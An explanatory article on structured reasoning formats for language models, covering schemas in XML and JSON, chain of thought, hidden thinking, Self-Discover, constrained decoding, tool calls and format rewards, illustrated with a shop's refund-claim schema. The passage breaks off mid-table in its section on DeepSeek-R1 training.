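# Structured intermediate reasoning in language model outputs: how it is done and how it fails

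## What a structured reasoning format is and why people use one

A structured reasoning format is a fixed layout of named sections that a language model must fill in before or alongside its final answer. A language model is a program that continues text; chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on one. Without further instructions, a model may answer a question at once or may reason in ordinary paragraphs first. To impose a structured format, a developer writes a schema, which specifies the analyses that must appear, their names, their order and the kind of content each should contain. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) calls this practice schema-guided reasoning. The models it studies fill in marking rubrics for chemistry answers and lists of yes-or-no questions about factual claims before giving a grade or a verdict.

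### One token at a time

A model writes its output in tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. To choose each token it runs one calculation over everything that stands before it: the instructions, the input and its own output so far. It adds the chosen token to the text and runs the calculation again. For an input x and output tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole output is therefore a product:

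P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends only on earlier tokens, so text the model writes can influence its answer only if that text comes before the answer. Even then, the model may write an analysis and give the same answer it would have given without it. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning determines the answer, and measuring it requires separate experiments.

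### A refund claim as an example

Suppose an online shop uses a model to handle refund claims. A customer wants $84 back for a coffee grinder whose glass jar arrived cracked. The model receives the claim, the customer's photograph, the shop's refund policy and the customer's order history. The schema asks for a policy analysis, an evidence analysis, a fraud analysis and a decision, in that order, and the decision must be one of three words: approve, deny or refer (to a member of staff). A complete output looks like this:

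```xml
<policy_analysis>
The policy refunds damaged goods if the customer reports the damage
within 30 days of delivery and sends a photograph. The parcel arrived
on 2 March and the report came on 14 March, so the claim is in time.
</policy_analysis>
<evidence_analysis>
The photograph shows a crack down one side of the glass jar. The order
number on the box matches the claim.
</evidence_analysis>
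<fraud_analysis>
The customer has placed 14 orders in three years and has claimed one
earlier refund. Nothing in the history suggests fraud.
</fraud_analysis>
<decision>approve</decision>
```

The labels in angle brackets are XML tags. XML is a notation for marking up text. An opening tag starts a section, a closing tag with a slash ends it, and sections can sit inside other sections. The developer chooses the tag names. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, says the model's training does not favor any particular tags, but it recommends names that fit the content they surround.

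JSON, the other common notation, stores the same content as pairs of keys and values:

```json
{
  "policy_analysis": "The policy refunds damaged goods if the customer reports the damage within 30 days of delivery and sends a photograph. The parcel arrived on 2 March and the report came on 14 March, so the claim is in time.",
  "evidence_analysis": "The photograph shows a crack down one side of the glass jar. The order number on the box matches the claim.",
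  "fraud_analysis": "The customer has placed 14 orders in three years and has claimed one earlier refund. Nothing in the history suggests fraud.",
  "decision": "approve"
}
```

A JSON value can be a string of text, a number, a true-or-false value, a list or another set of key-value pairs. The syntax is strict, so a comma after the last pair makes the whole object invalid. Tagged text tolerates more errors in practice, because many developers search for the text between opening and closing tags instead of using a full XML parser. Somov and colleagues, for instance, extracted their models' analyses and answers with simple pattern matching.

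A parser, the piece of software that reads such an output, returns the same four fields from either version:

| Field | What the parser returns | Where the shop might send it |
|---|---|---|
| policy_analysis | text: "The policy refunds damaged goods …" | case record |
| evidence_analysis | text: "The photograph shows a crack …" | case record |
| fraud_analysis | text: "The customer has placed 14 orders …" | case record and fraud team |
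| decision | the word "approve" | payment system |

The payment system needs only the last row. The parsing step does not compare the decision with the analyses, so an output that described a forged photograph and then approved the claim would still pass.

### From scratchpads to hidden thinking

Giving a model room for intermediate work predates ChatGPT by about a year. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) addressed a limitation of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of computation before it produces an output, however hard the problem. They trained models to write the steps of a calculation into a "scratchpad" before the result. For 29 + 57, the model wrote out the units, the carry and the tens, and then the answer, 86. This lets the model spend more computation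 on a longer problem and use the written results instead of keeping everything internally.

Scratchpads improved accuracy substantially on some tasks. Nye and colleagues asked a model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to evaluate polynomials after seeing four worked examples in the prompt. Its accuracy was 8.8% without a scratchpad and 20.1% with one. A smaller model that they trained on the task improved from 31.8% to 50.7%. But the scratchpad did not always help. After training on only 374 tasks, a model predicting the output of human-written Python programs was right 5% of the time with a scratchpad and 10% without one. This work already used both of today's notations, with a pair of tags around the scratchpad for sums and JSON for the value of every variable in the program traces.

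In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got a similar effect without any training. They put eight worked examples into the prompt, each with its reasoning written out in plain sentences, and the model imitated them. They named this reasoning a chain of thought. It is also called free-form reasoning because it follows no required layout. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, the largest GPT and PaLM models of the time more than doubled their scores. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly. On single-step problems, the gain was tiny or negative. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to produce a chain of thought without worked examples.

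Once models wrote their reasoning in the output, software that used the answer had to find it among the steps. Anthropic's 2024 guide *Let Claude think* advised developers to ask for the reasoning inside "thinking" tags and the result inside "answer" tags. A later Anthropic guide arranged the options by complexity. A basic prompt adds only "think step-by-step". A guided prompt lists what to think about. For a fundraising email, the list was first which message might appeal to the donor and then which parts of the charity's program would. A structured prompt keeps the list and adds the tags. The refund format goes further by giving each item on the list its own section.

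OpenAI published a JSON counterpart in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* in August 2024. Its example schema has a list of reasoning steps followed by an answer, and is applied to the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. The separate reasoning field was meant "to improve the final quality of the response". With the same release, OpenAI's service introduced constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the schema.

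At that time, Anthropic could still tell developers that Claude could not think privately and return only the answer. That changed with reasoning models, which produce reasoning text, their hidden thinking, before the visible output begins. OpenAI says this text can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which developers pay for but cannot read. Similarly, Anthropic's *Thinking* says that developers receive either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, and that no setting returns the raw text. Models with published weights can be more open. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the gpt-oss models write their raw reasoning to a separate "analysis" channel.

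Developers can no longer turn off hidden thinking on the strongest models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject requests to disable it, although they may skip it on easy questions, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects a reasoning effort of "none". A developer who adds a structured reasoning format to one of these models is therefore usually adding a second layer of reasoning to the hidden one.

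### Three places where reasoning can stand

The model in the refund example could assess the customer's photograph in its hidden thinking, in the evidence analysis, or in an explanation after the decision. The location affects what the reasoning can do and who can read it.

A model produces hidden thinking before the rest of its output, and Anthropic states that Claude uses this thinking to produce the final answer. The developer's schema normally governs only the visible output, so it cannot require the model to consider fraud in its hidden thinking, or to consider fraud separately from policy there.

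The visible sections follow the schema, and staff at the shop can read them in full. The sections come before the decision, so they can influence it. On a reasoning model, however, they come after the hidden thinking, so the model may have already reached "approve" before it wrote the first tag. It may instead have worked out the case section by section, and the output can look the same either way.

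An explanation written after the answer may inform a reader, but it cannot change the answer. Wei and colleagues tested this by moving the chain of thought after the answer, and their models solved about as many problems as they did with no reasoning. Prompt writers can easily create this order by accident. Google Cloud's *Instruct the model to explain its reasoning* includes a prompt for JSON with the final answer in an "answer" field, followed by the steps in a "think" field. A model that writes the fields in that order will answer before it reasons. If a reasoning model does this, the explanation still cannot affect the answer, but the model did not necessarily make it up, because the explanation may restate work done in its hidden thinking.

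The distinction between hidden thinking and visible sections also matters when wording prompts. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that telling the model to echo or transcribe its internal reasoning in the response can trigger a refusal. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* extends the warning to several newer models and to old prompts that ask for reasoning in "thinking" tags, but keeps that method as a fallback for when thinking is off. A section like the fraud analysis asks for findings about the customer's claim, not the model's internal reasoning. Still, anyone moving an old prompt to a new model should check that the model does not refuse it.

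### What people expect from these formats

Developers and researchers give roughly five reasons for using structured reasoning formats. Each is a testable claim, and one might hold for a given format while another does not.

The oldest reason, and the one behind scratchpads, is that a model should do better if it has room to compute before it commits to an answer. Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra tokens alone could explain their gains by having models print a row of dots, as long as the equation the problem called for, in place of the reasoning. This did about as well as answering directly, so the content of the steps mattered for those models. In the refund case, the claim would be that the shop gets more correct decisions with three analyses than with only a verdict. On a reasoning model, the sections would have to add something to what hidden thinking already provides, and enough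 to justify making the output longer and slower.

People also use structured formats in the hope that the model will cover every relevant topic. A free-form answer might never mention fraud, whereas a schema with a fraud section forces the model to write something about it. Anthropic's 2024 guide recommended listing the steps in a prompt for the same reason, to ensure that Claude "thinks through all the necessary factors". Anthropic's guide to XML tags gives the example of a software contract review. Without tags, the model writes a loose paragraph, while with tags it goes clause by clause and compares each of the main clauses with the company's standard terms. This is weak evidence for the tags themselves, because the tagged prompt also described the company and explicitly asked for the comparison. Whether a model that must fill in a section actually carries out the check named in its heading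 still has to be tested.

Extraction, the most mundane of the five reasons, means that software can read the decision field without interpreting any prose, and an application can show different fields in different places. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a math tutor that displays each step of a solution separately from the final answer. The claimed benefit is only that the fields will be present and readable, and OpenAI notes that the values inside a valid object can still be wrong.

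People also want to inspect the reasoning and correct it. Wei and colleagues described a chain of thought as an "interpretable window" that might show where the reasoning went wrong, but said that fully characterizing the computation behind an answer remained an open question. They read 50 chains that had led one model to a wrong answer and found that 46% were almost right, with a slip such as an arithmetic error or one missing step. A reader could plausibly fix mistakes that small. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) says scratchpads give outsiders more to verify but do not validate the move from one step to the next. Somov and colleagues describe what practitioners hope to do when the reasoning is divided into sections. A doctor could correct an item on a diagnostic checklist, or a teacher could adjust a rubric score, and the final decision would change to match. Both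 examples assume that the sections show what led to the decision and that the model will act on an edited section.

Finally, a fixed format should make records comparable across cases. If every refund decision comes with a fraud analysis, an auditor can compare the analyses or search for all approvals in which the analysis mentions repeated claims. *Chain of Thought*, documentation from the software vendor dottxt, argues for short, bounded fields on these grounds, saying that raw reasoning text has unpredictable length, gives reviewers no structure to scan and drifts away from the input. However, these comparisons are reliable only if a statement such as "nothing in the history suggests fraud" reflects the same check in every case.

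## Choosing the sections and their order

### Whether to ask for visible sections at all

If the refund shop needed only a verdict, it could drop the three analyses and leave the reasoning to the model's hidden thinking. Vendors now tend to recommend this approach for reasoning models. As of December 2026, Anthropic tells developers to prefer general instructions over prescribed steps. It says a prompt such as "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a plan written by hand, but gives no figures. An older Anthropic guide, written when developers still set a token budget for thinking, gave prescribed steps a larger role. It told developers to start with a general instruction, read the model's thinking, and then add specific steps based on what they read. This is harder with the newest models, which return at most a summary of their thinking. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*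 gave similar advice in 2025, telling developers to keep prompts simple and leave out "think step by step" because the models already reason internally.

Anthropic still recommends numbered steps when order or completeness matters, and separate calls when a developer needs to inspect intermediate outputs or enforce a particular sequence. The refund shop has reason to keep visible sections because its fraud team reads the fraud analysis. Those sections should specify the findings the shop wants on record and let the model decide how to reach them.

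*When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that explicit reasoning can make them worse at following instructions, even simple ones such as writing at least 400 words.

### Letting the model write the plan

Once a developer has decided to have sections, someone has to choose what goes in them. Zhou, Pujara and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Discover*, gave that job to the model. Their method has four steps:

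1. Select. The model reads 39 general hints for solving problems, such as "How can I simplify the problem so that it is easier to solve?", and a few example questions without answers. It picks the hints that suit the task.
2. Adapt. It rewrites each chosen hint for the task. For arithmetic, "break the problem into subproblems" becomes "calculate each arithmetic operation in order".
3. Implement. It turns the adapted hints into a JSON plan with named keys and empty values, using a human-written plan for a different task as a model.
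4. Solve. For each question, the model receives the plan and fills in the values, ending with the answer. The prompt warns it not to simply rephrase the keys.

The first three steps normally run once per task, so each question still takes a single call.

One test question lists the drawing commands for a shape and asks what the shape is. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model concluded the outline was not closed and answered "kite". The Self-Discover plan required the model to list every line's endpoints before judging whether the outline was closed, and the model correctly answered "heptagon".

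Zhou and colleagues tested Self-Discover on 25 tasks. Of these, 23 came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning problems. The other two were T4D, in which the model must work out what people in a story believe and choose an action, and 200 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. For MATH, they generated a new plan for every question. They compared Self-Discover with direct answers, chain of thought, and plan-and-solve, in which the model drafts a free-form plan and then follows it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

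| Model and method | BIG-Bench Hard | T4D | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, direct answer | 56 | 30 | 45 |
| PaLM 2-L, chain of thought | 60 | 40 | 42 |
| PaLM 2-L, plan-and-solve | 61 | 42 | 49 |
| PaLM 2-L, Self-Discover | 67 | 69 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 58 | 51 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 75 | 52 | 71 |
| GPT-4, plan-and-solve | 73 | 53 | 70 |
| GPT-4, Self-Discover | 81 | 85 | 73 |

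The gains on MATH were small, even though the researchers judged that a human expert could have solved the problem by following PaLM 2-L's plan in 87.5% of cases. About three quarters of the failures came from computation mistakes the model made while filling in the plan's sections.

These scores do not show that JSON helped, because the chain-of-thought prompts lacked the task-specific plan as well as the JSON format. Gunasekara and Ratnayake (2025), in *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover*, tested the format separately. They kept the select and adapt steps, then had the model write and follow its plan in either JSON or prose. Prose plans scored higher in every comparison. On 200 MATH questions, Llama 3.1 405B scored 75.5% with prose plans and 63.5% with JSON plans, and Mistral Large scored 76.5% and 67.5%. On the other two benchmarks, prose led by 2 to 6 points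 when the model saw no example questions.

They also compared writing a plan for each question with using a single plan for the whole task, and on T4D this choice mattered far more than the notation. Llama scored 100% and Mistral 96.6% with one JSON plan based on ten examples, but only 73.2% and 76.1% with a new JSON plan for each question. T4D questions closely resemble each other. The shop's refund claims do too, which favors a fixed schema. On the more varied BIG-Bench Hard, the two approaches scored within a few points of each other.

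### Asking about known mistakes

A developer who has watched a model fail can write questions aimed at those failures. *Attentive Reasoning Queries* (Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz, 2025) does this for Parlant, a framework for customer-service chatbots from the authors' company. A Parlant chatbot follows rules of the form "when X, then Y". Two of the paper's example rules apply when a customer is ordering a pizza: offer a 2-for-1 special, and never recommend pineapple. The chatbot should make the offer once but avoid pineapple throughout the conversation. A model that checks only whether the customer is ordering a pizza will repeat the offer in every message.

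Their remedy is a JSON schema whose keys are questions. For each rule, the model first copies out the condition and explains whether it holds. It then copies out the action and works through whether the chatbot has already performed it, whether it is one-time or continuing, and whether something new in the conversation calls for doing it again. Finally, it scores the rule from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more activates the rule. The model writes its response after answering questions like these, and a developer can add a last set of questions to check the response and trigger a new attempt if it fails.

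The copying is deliberate. Models recall text near the end of their input better than text in the middle, so repeating an instruction just before it applies should make the model more likely to follow it. Karov and colleagues also suspect that repetition strengthens the link between the general rule and the case at hand, but did not test this.

They ran 87 test conversations five times each on GPT-4o, and a second model judged most of the responses against preset criteria. The chatbot succeeded in 81.5% of runs with no written reasoning, 86.1% with free-form reasoning and 90.2% with the targeted questions. The lead over free-form reasoning equals three to four conversations out of 87. The cases that succeeded only with the targeted questions mostly involved deciding whether to apply a rule again or avoiding offers of services that the business does not provide.

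Two features of the test weaken this result. The developers wrote both the questions and the test conversations. The worked examples in the prompts also showed reasoning only for the targeted questions. Those for free-form reasoning showed just the final response, so part of the advantage may come from better examples.

The model wrote fewer tokens on average with the targeted questions than with free-form reasoning when choosing which rules applied (289 versus 405), but more when writing the reply to the customer (596 versus 330). Short, closed questions saved text on the first task, which is basically classification.

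### Turning a checklist into typed fields

Somov and colleagues use the term schema-guided reasoning for structured formats in general. The developer Rinat Abdullin uses it for a more specific practice, which skills.sh's *solo-sgr* describes as translating an expert's mental checklist into a schema and enforcing it with constrained decoding. Each checklist item becomes a typed field, such as short text, a true-or-false value or a choice from a fixed list.

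Abdullin, in *Demo for a Schema-Guided Reasoning (Business Assistant)*, applies this to an assistant that sells online courses. At every step, GPT-4o fills in four fields in order:

| Field | Permitted content |
|---|---|
| current state | free text |
| remaining steps | a list of one to five brief steps |
| task completed | true or false |
| action | one of six commands, such as "issue invoice" or "send email", with its details |

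The program carries out the action, adds the result to the conversation and has the model fill in the same four fields again, up to 20 times. It discards every planned step after the first, so the model has to plan again using what it has just learned. If the model finds a rule in the customer database against selling a certain course to a certain buyer, it can take that rule into account in its next plan.

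The types prevent some mistakes. The model cannot issue an invoice with a discount above 50%, because the schema does not allow it. But when a task calls for three times another customer's 5% discount, the schema allows 10 as well as the correct answer, 15. Abdullin leaves the invoice totals to ordinary code, noting that language models should not be trusted with math. The demo shows how to build such a system, but it includes no accuracy test.

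### How many fields, and what goes in them

A schema with many fields is harder to fill in. In *SEAR*, Zhang, Zheng and Xu (2026) used a model judge, a language model that assesses other models' outputs, to record around 100 facts about each conversation on a commercial AI service. When they requested all the fields in one call, the JSON was frequently malformed or incomplete. They split the job into four calls, each with access to the earlier results. Long schemas can also lower accuracy even when the output is well formed. The refund format is much smaller, but it could grow to this size if a shop added a field after every complaint.

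Zhang and colleagues gave every field a self-contained description covering what the field means, which part of the input to consult, how to choose a value and how to treat borderline cases. They also used labels with written definitions instead of numerical scores, because earlier research had found that model judges do not reliably distinguish nearby scores such as 90 and 93. They did not run their own comparison of labels and scores.

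Even with these descriptions, the judge sometimes treated its own instructions as part of the conversation it was judging. For example, if its prompt required JSON output, it might record that the user had asked for a particular format. GPT-5-mini at low reasoning effort did this in 7.3% of 300 conversations, while the stronger GPT-5.2 at high effort never did.

dottxt favors short reasoning fields in which the model cites evidence from the input and briefly summarizes the decision. At the shop, the evidence could be a line quoted from the refund policy.

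### Writing down the right object

Sometimes the most useful section describes the thing the question is about rather than analyzing it. Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, using puzzles about cause and effect. Each puzzle lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, then makes a causal claim. The right answer is "yes" only if the claim holds in every causal graph (a diagram with arrows from causes to effects) that fits the listed facts.

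Suppose that rain and a sprinkler are independent, but each is correlated with a wet lawn. If no other variables are involved, only one graph fits, in which rain and the sprinkler both cause the wet lawn. Suppose instead that rain, a wet lawn and muddy shoes are all correlated, but rain and muddy shoes are independent once we know the state of the lawn. Three graphs fit these facts, including an absurd one in which muddy shoes wet the lawn and the wet lawn causes rain. The statistics alone don't rule that graph out, so the answer to whether they imply that rain causes the wet lawn is "no".

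A diagram called a CPDAG can summarize all the graphs that fit. It has an arrow wherever the graphs agree on the direction and a plain line wherever they differ. In Sun and colleagues' method, the model first fills in a schema with the variables, the connected and unconnected pairs, the places where two causes share an effect, the arrows, and the plain lines. In a second turn, it gets this summary back and checks the claim against it. The model does all of this without an outside solver.

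The table shows single-run results for two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model on 1,162 puzzles. The scores are F1 scores for "yes" answers, which combine the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of the puzzles whose correct answer is "yes" that it identifies. Plain accuracy would be misleading because a model that always said "no" would be right 85% of the time.

| What the model does | Turns | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-27B |
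|---|---|---|---|
| Follows detailed causal instructions and answers | 1 | 75.9 | 73.0 |
| Follows instructions worded around the graph, but need not write it down, and answers | 1 | 74.5 | not run |
| Writes a prose analysis, then answers | 2 | not run | 67.6 |
| Writes the graph in fixed fields, then answers | 2 | 85.7 | 86.4 |

Either of two differences could explain why Qwen3.6 scored 74.5 in one condition and 85.7 in the other. The lower-scoring prompt described the graph but did not require the model to write it out, and it gave the model no second turn. The prose test on Qwen3.5 helps to separate these explanations. There the model had a second turn but no graph in fixed fields, and it did worse than with a single turn, giving 71 wrong "yes" answers, up from 27. So a second turn is not enough without the graph. The researchers did not test having the model write the graph and answer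 in the same output, which is how most structured reasoning formats, including the shop's, work.

The gain on Qwen3.5 held up across three repeats of the main comparison, although its size varied from 4 to 13 points. The gain also depended on telling the model how to construct the graph. With the same schema but only a minimal instruction to produce a causal analysis, the score fell to 36.2, compared with 73.0 without any schema. Turning off hidden thinking lowered the score from 86.4 to 72.0, so the written graph did not replace hidden thinking. On a smaller Qwen model, however, turning it off improved the score.

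Sun and colleagues also tested whether the model used the graph by replacing it with another valid graph that implied the opposite answer. The model's answer switched in 90% of 192 cases when it was given only the graph and the claim, but in only 28% when it was also given the original facts. A refund model is always given the original claim, so it too may disregard the contents of a section.

The method did not work on every task. On puzzles about the relative positions of objects, one version of GPT-5.6 scored 83.1% with a typed graph and 70.6% with a prose summary, but 99.7% when it answered directly from the story. On puzzles about family relationships, it scored 17.8% with a typed graph and 70.6% with prose. Supplying the correct graph raised the score to only 34.1%, because the model struggled to work out relationships from it. A fixed object helps when the model can build it correctly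 and read the answer from it.

### Where the decision should stand

The decision belongs after the analyses. Wei and colleagues found that the chain of thought lost its benefit when they moved it after the answer. The evidence from model judges is less clear. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023), Chiang and Lee had ChatGPT rate texts and compared its ratings with human ones. Asking for an explanation brought the ratings closer to the human ones than asking for a bare number, even when the explanation came after the rating. An explanation written after the rating cannot have improved it, so in that case the request itself must have made the difference.

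Zhang and colleagues ran a more recent test with reasoning models. They added a temporary text field at the start of each schema, where the judge was to identify the user's task, work out the values of the other fields and check them for consistency. Software deleted this field before storing the record. On 300 conversations labeled by people, the field lowered GPT-5-mini's error rate from 10.4% to 9.9% at low reasoning effort and from 9.3% to 9.2% at high effort. Raising the effort lowered the error rate more than adding the field did. The field had a clearer effect on consistency, reducing the number of self-contradictory records from 34 to 9 at low effort and from 11 to 2 at high effort. The test compared having the field at the start with having no field, and did not try the field at the end, so it does not measure how order affects a reasoning model.

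The order of the analyses matters too, because the model can read each one when writing the next. A fraud analysis that follows a very favorable evidence analysis may rely on it. If the shop wants the two to be independent, it has to request them in separate calls.

### The refund schema revised

Here is the grinder claim again under a revised schema:

```json
{
  "claim_type": "damaged",
  "policy_rule": "Refund if the customer reports the damage within 30 days of delivery and sends a photograph.",
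  "photo_shows": "A crack down one side of the glass jar. The order number on the box matches the claim.",
  "photo_supports_claim": "yes",
  "past_refunds": "One in 14 orders over three years.",
  "fraud_signs": [],
  "open_questions": [],
  "decision": "approve"
}
```

The revised schema replaces the policy analysis with a claim type, chosen from a fixed list, and the text of the rule that applies. Copying the rule puts it close to the decision, as in the targeted questions for Parlant, and lets a reviewer see at once if the model picked the wrong rule. The schema also drops the deadline calculation, because the shop's software can subtract the delivery date from the report date and tell the model that the customer reported the damage 12 days after delivery.

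The model describes what it sees in the photograph before it chooses a label, so the description can inform the label. The permitted labels are "yes", "no" and "cannot tell". Without "cannot tell", the model would be more likely to invent a finding when the photograph is blurred.

The fraud analysis now starts with the customer's refund history, which staff can compare with the shop's own records. A list of up to three warning signs follows, each with an order number. The list may be empty, so the model does not have to invent a warning sign for every honest customer. Open questions get their own list because the old format had no place for them, even though the model could refer a case to staff.

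The decision still comes last and must still be one of the three permitted words. The prompt explains each field, including which document to consult and how to handle borderline cases, but gives no instructions on how the model should think before it starts writing.

Finally, the labels and lists, unlike the original format, let software stop any approval in which the photograph does not support the claim or a question remains open, and send it to a member of staff. Zhang and colleagues used similar rules to remove contradictory records. For GPT-5-mini at low effort without the reasoning field, this cut the error rate by a relative 7.5%. At high effort with the field, the rules removed only two records, and the error rate rose slightly.

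## Getting the model to keep to the format

Developers have four ways to get a model to follow a schema. They can describe the format in the prompt, block invalid tokens through constrained decoding, have the model submit its answer as a tool call, or use a model that was rewarded in training for following the format. Prompting and training only make valid output more likely. Constrained decoding can guarantee valid output if the model finishes writing. A tool call has the same guarantee only if the vendor applies constrained decoding to it.

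### Instructions and examples in the prompt

A prompt for the refund format would list the eight fields, give the permitted values and show one or two completed claims. This works with any model and any notation, but it does not prevent the model from departing from the format. Anthropic warns that even careful prompting can produce invalid JSON, missing fields and inconsistent data types. OpenAI says that a schema in the instructions for its gpt-oss models influences the output but does not guarantee a match.

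Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, tested models on about 40,000 JSON schemas and found that the latest models of the time still struggled to write valid JSON. The tests included escaping, which means marking a quotation mark inside a string so that it does not end the string. A model that handles refunds needs this skill whenever it quotes a customer.

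### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding works on the probabilities from which the model's tokens are drawn. Software first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output. Before each token, a parser reads the text so far and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. If s is the text so far and t is a candidate for the next token, the new probability is:

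P′(t | s) = P(t | s) × valid(s, t) / Σᵤ [P(u | s) × valid(s, u)]

Here valid(s, t) is 1 if at least one valid output begins with s followed by t, and 0 if none does. The sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

Suppose the model has reached the decision field for a grinder with a small scratch, and only three tokens have more than a negligible probability. One of them is "partial", the start of "partial refund", which the shop does not offer.

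| Token | Model's probability | Permitted | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 0.30 | yes | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 |
| deny | 0.20 | yes | 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40 |
| partial | 0.50 | no | 0 |

"Approve" is still one and a half times as likely as "deny". But the model's most probable answer has disappeared, and the output doesn't record it. If the shop had relied on the prompt alone, repeated "partial" decisions would have shown that the schema lacked an option.

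*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that the method requires access to the model's probabilities, so developers could not use it with hosted services such as OpenAI's. The vendors now run it on their own servers. The method also depends on correct software. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), which introduces a faster tool for masking, reports that other tools often crash or produce incorrect outputs.

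The prompt still needs to describe the format when decoding is constrained. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) excluded constrained decoding without format instructions from their experiments because it produced incoherent text.

### How masking changes the model's choices

In the scratched-grinder example, masking preserved the relative probabilities of the permitted answers, but it can change them when an answer takes more than one token.

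Suppose the model writes "refer" as the tokens "re" and "fer", and "reject" as "re" and "ject". The schema permits "approve", "deny" and "refer", but not "reject". For the first token, the model gives "re" a probability of 0.6, "deny" 0.3 and "approve" 0.1. After "re", it gives "ject" 0.9 and "fer" 0.1.

All three first tokens can begin a permitted word, so masking blocks none of them. If the model writes "re", masking blocks "ject" and leaves "refer" as the only possible word.

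| Decision | Without constraints | Model's own distribution over permitted words | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| reject | 54% | not permitted | not permitted |
| deny | 30% | 65% | 30% |
| approve | 10% | 22% | 10% |
| refer | 6% | 13% | 60% |

Without constraints, the model would turn down 84% of such claims, using either word. With masking, it sends 60% of them to staff. The third column shows what would happen if the shop let the model write freely and discarded every "reject" answer.

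Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated the effect on Mixtral, an open-weight model. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that permitted only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. Under masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model started with 0 about half the time, and from there it could only write 00000.

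To match the model's own distribution over valid outputs, the software would have to weight each token by what is likely to follow it:

Q(t | s) = P(t | s) × c(s, t) / Σᵤ [P(u | s) × c(s, u)]

The new term, c(s, t), is the probability that the model, writing freely after s and t, would produce a valid output. In the refund example it is 0.1 for "re" and 1 for the other two tokens. The weights are therefore 0.06, 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to the 13%, 65% and 22% in the third column. Masking amounts to replacing every c above zero with 1.

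Computing c exactly is infeasible for a real model because it would require considering every possible continuation. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, instead estimates c from the outputs it generates. It produces the first output by ordinary masking and records how much probability the masking removed at each step. It then lowers its estimates of c along that path and generates again. In the refund example, the first output is likely to be "refer". Because 90% of the probability after "re" belonged to an invalid token, ASAp would cut its estimate for "re" from 1 to 0.1, and the next output would already have the right probabilities. Park and colleagues proved that the estimates converge on the true values as the number of outputs grows.

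ASAp can converge very slowly to the target distribution. In a test of Mistral-7B on 36 tasks, most of which involved writing a short program to a specification, ASAp had barely moved toward that distribution on some tasks after 2,000 outputs. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp has to come across each error before it can rule it out, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the output. Overall, ASAp and masking solved almost the same set of problems, but sometimes at very different rates. On one task, ASAp wrote a correct program 1,588 times out of 2,000 and masking only 12 times. On another, ASAp was correct 69 times and masking 363, because masking happened to favor the most likely answer.

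*TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) compares ASAp with two newer approaches. One extends many partial outputs in parallel and periodically resamples them, which suits graphics processors but takes more memory. The other repeatedly revises a complete output by regenerating it from some point onward and can converge quickly on structured tasks.

A simpler remedy for a shop that needs one decision per claim is to list the permitted words in the prompt, which should make "reject" unlikely, and to avoid labels that begin the same way as a probable wrong answer. Masking may have only a modest effect on accuracy in any case, since Lee and colleagues attribute most of the loss they measured to the prompt rather than to masking.

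### Forced tool calls

A tool call is a request from the model to run a function in the developer's software. The developer describes the function and its arguments, and the model replies with the function's name and a JSON object containing the arguments. Many services let developers force the model to call a particular tool. The refund shop could define a tool called "record_decision" whose arguments are the eight fields of its schema. The tool would only have to store them.

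Forcing the call ensures that the model uses the tool, but not that the arguments are valid. That requires a strict mode, which Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* describes as guaranteeing that the arguments match the tool's schema. Anthropic enforces this with constrained decoding, so a strict tool call and a constrained JSON response offer the same protection. The choice between them depends mostly on the task. A tool call suits a model that has to look up the order before deciding and then take an action, while a JSON response suits one that only has to report a decision.

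### Training the model to use a format

Training can make a format habitual. The best-documented case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it trained a reasoning model, first in an experimental version called R1-Zero. The prompt told the model to put its reasoning in "think" tags and its answer in "answer" tags. Simple rules then scored each output:

reward = accuracy reward + format reward

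The accuracy reward depended on whether the answer was correct. The format reward was for putting the reasoning inside the "think" tags; the paper's description of it does not mention the "answer" tags. The two rewards had equal weight.

For each question, the model wrote 16 outputs, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely. More precisely, each output's advantage was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose each reward is worth one point and a group has just four outputs:

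| Output | Accuracy | Format | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
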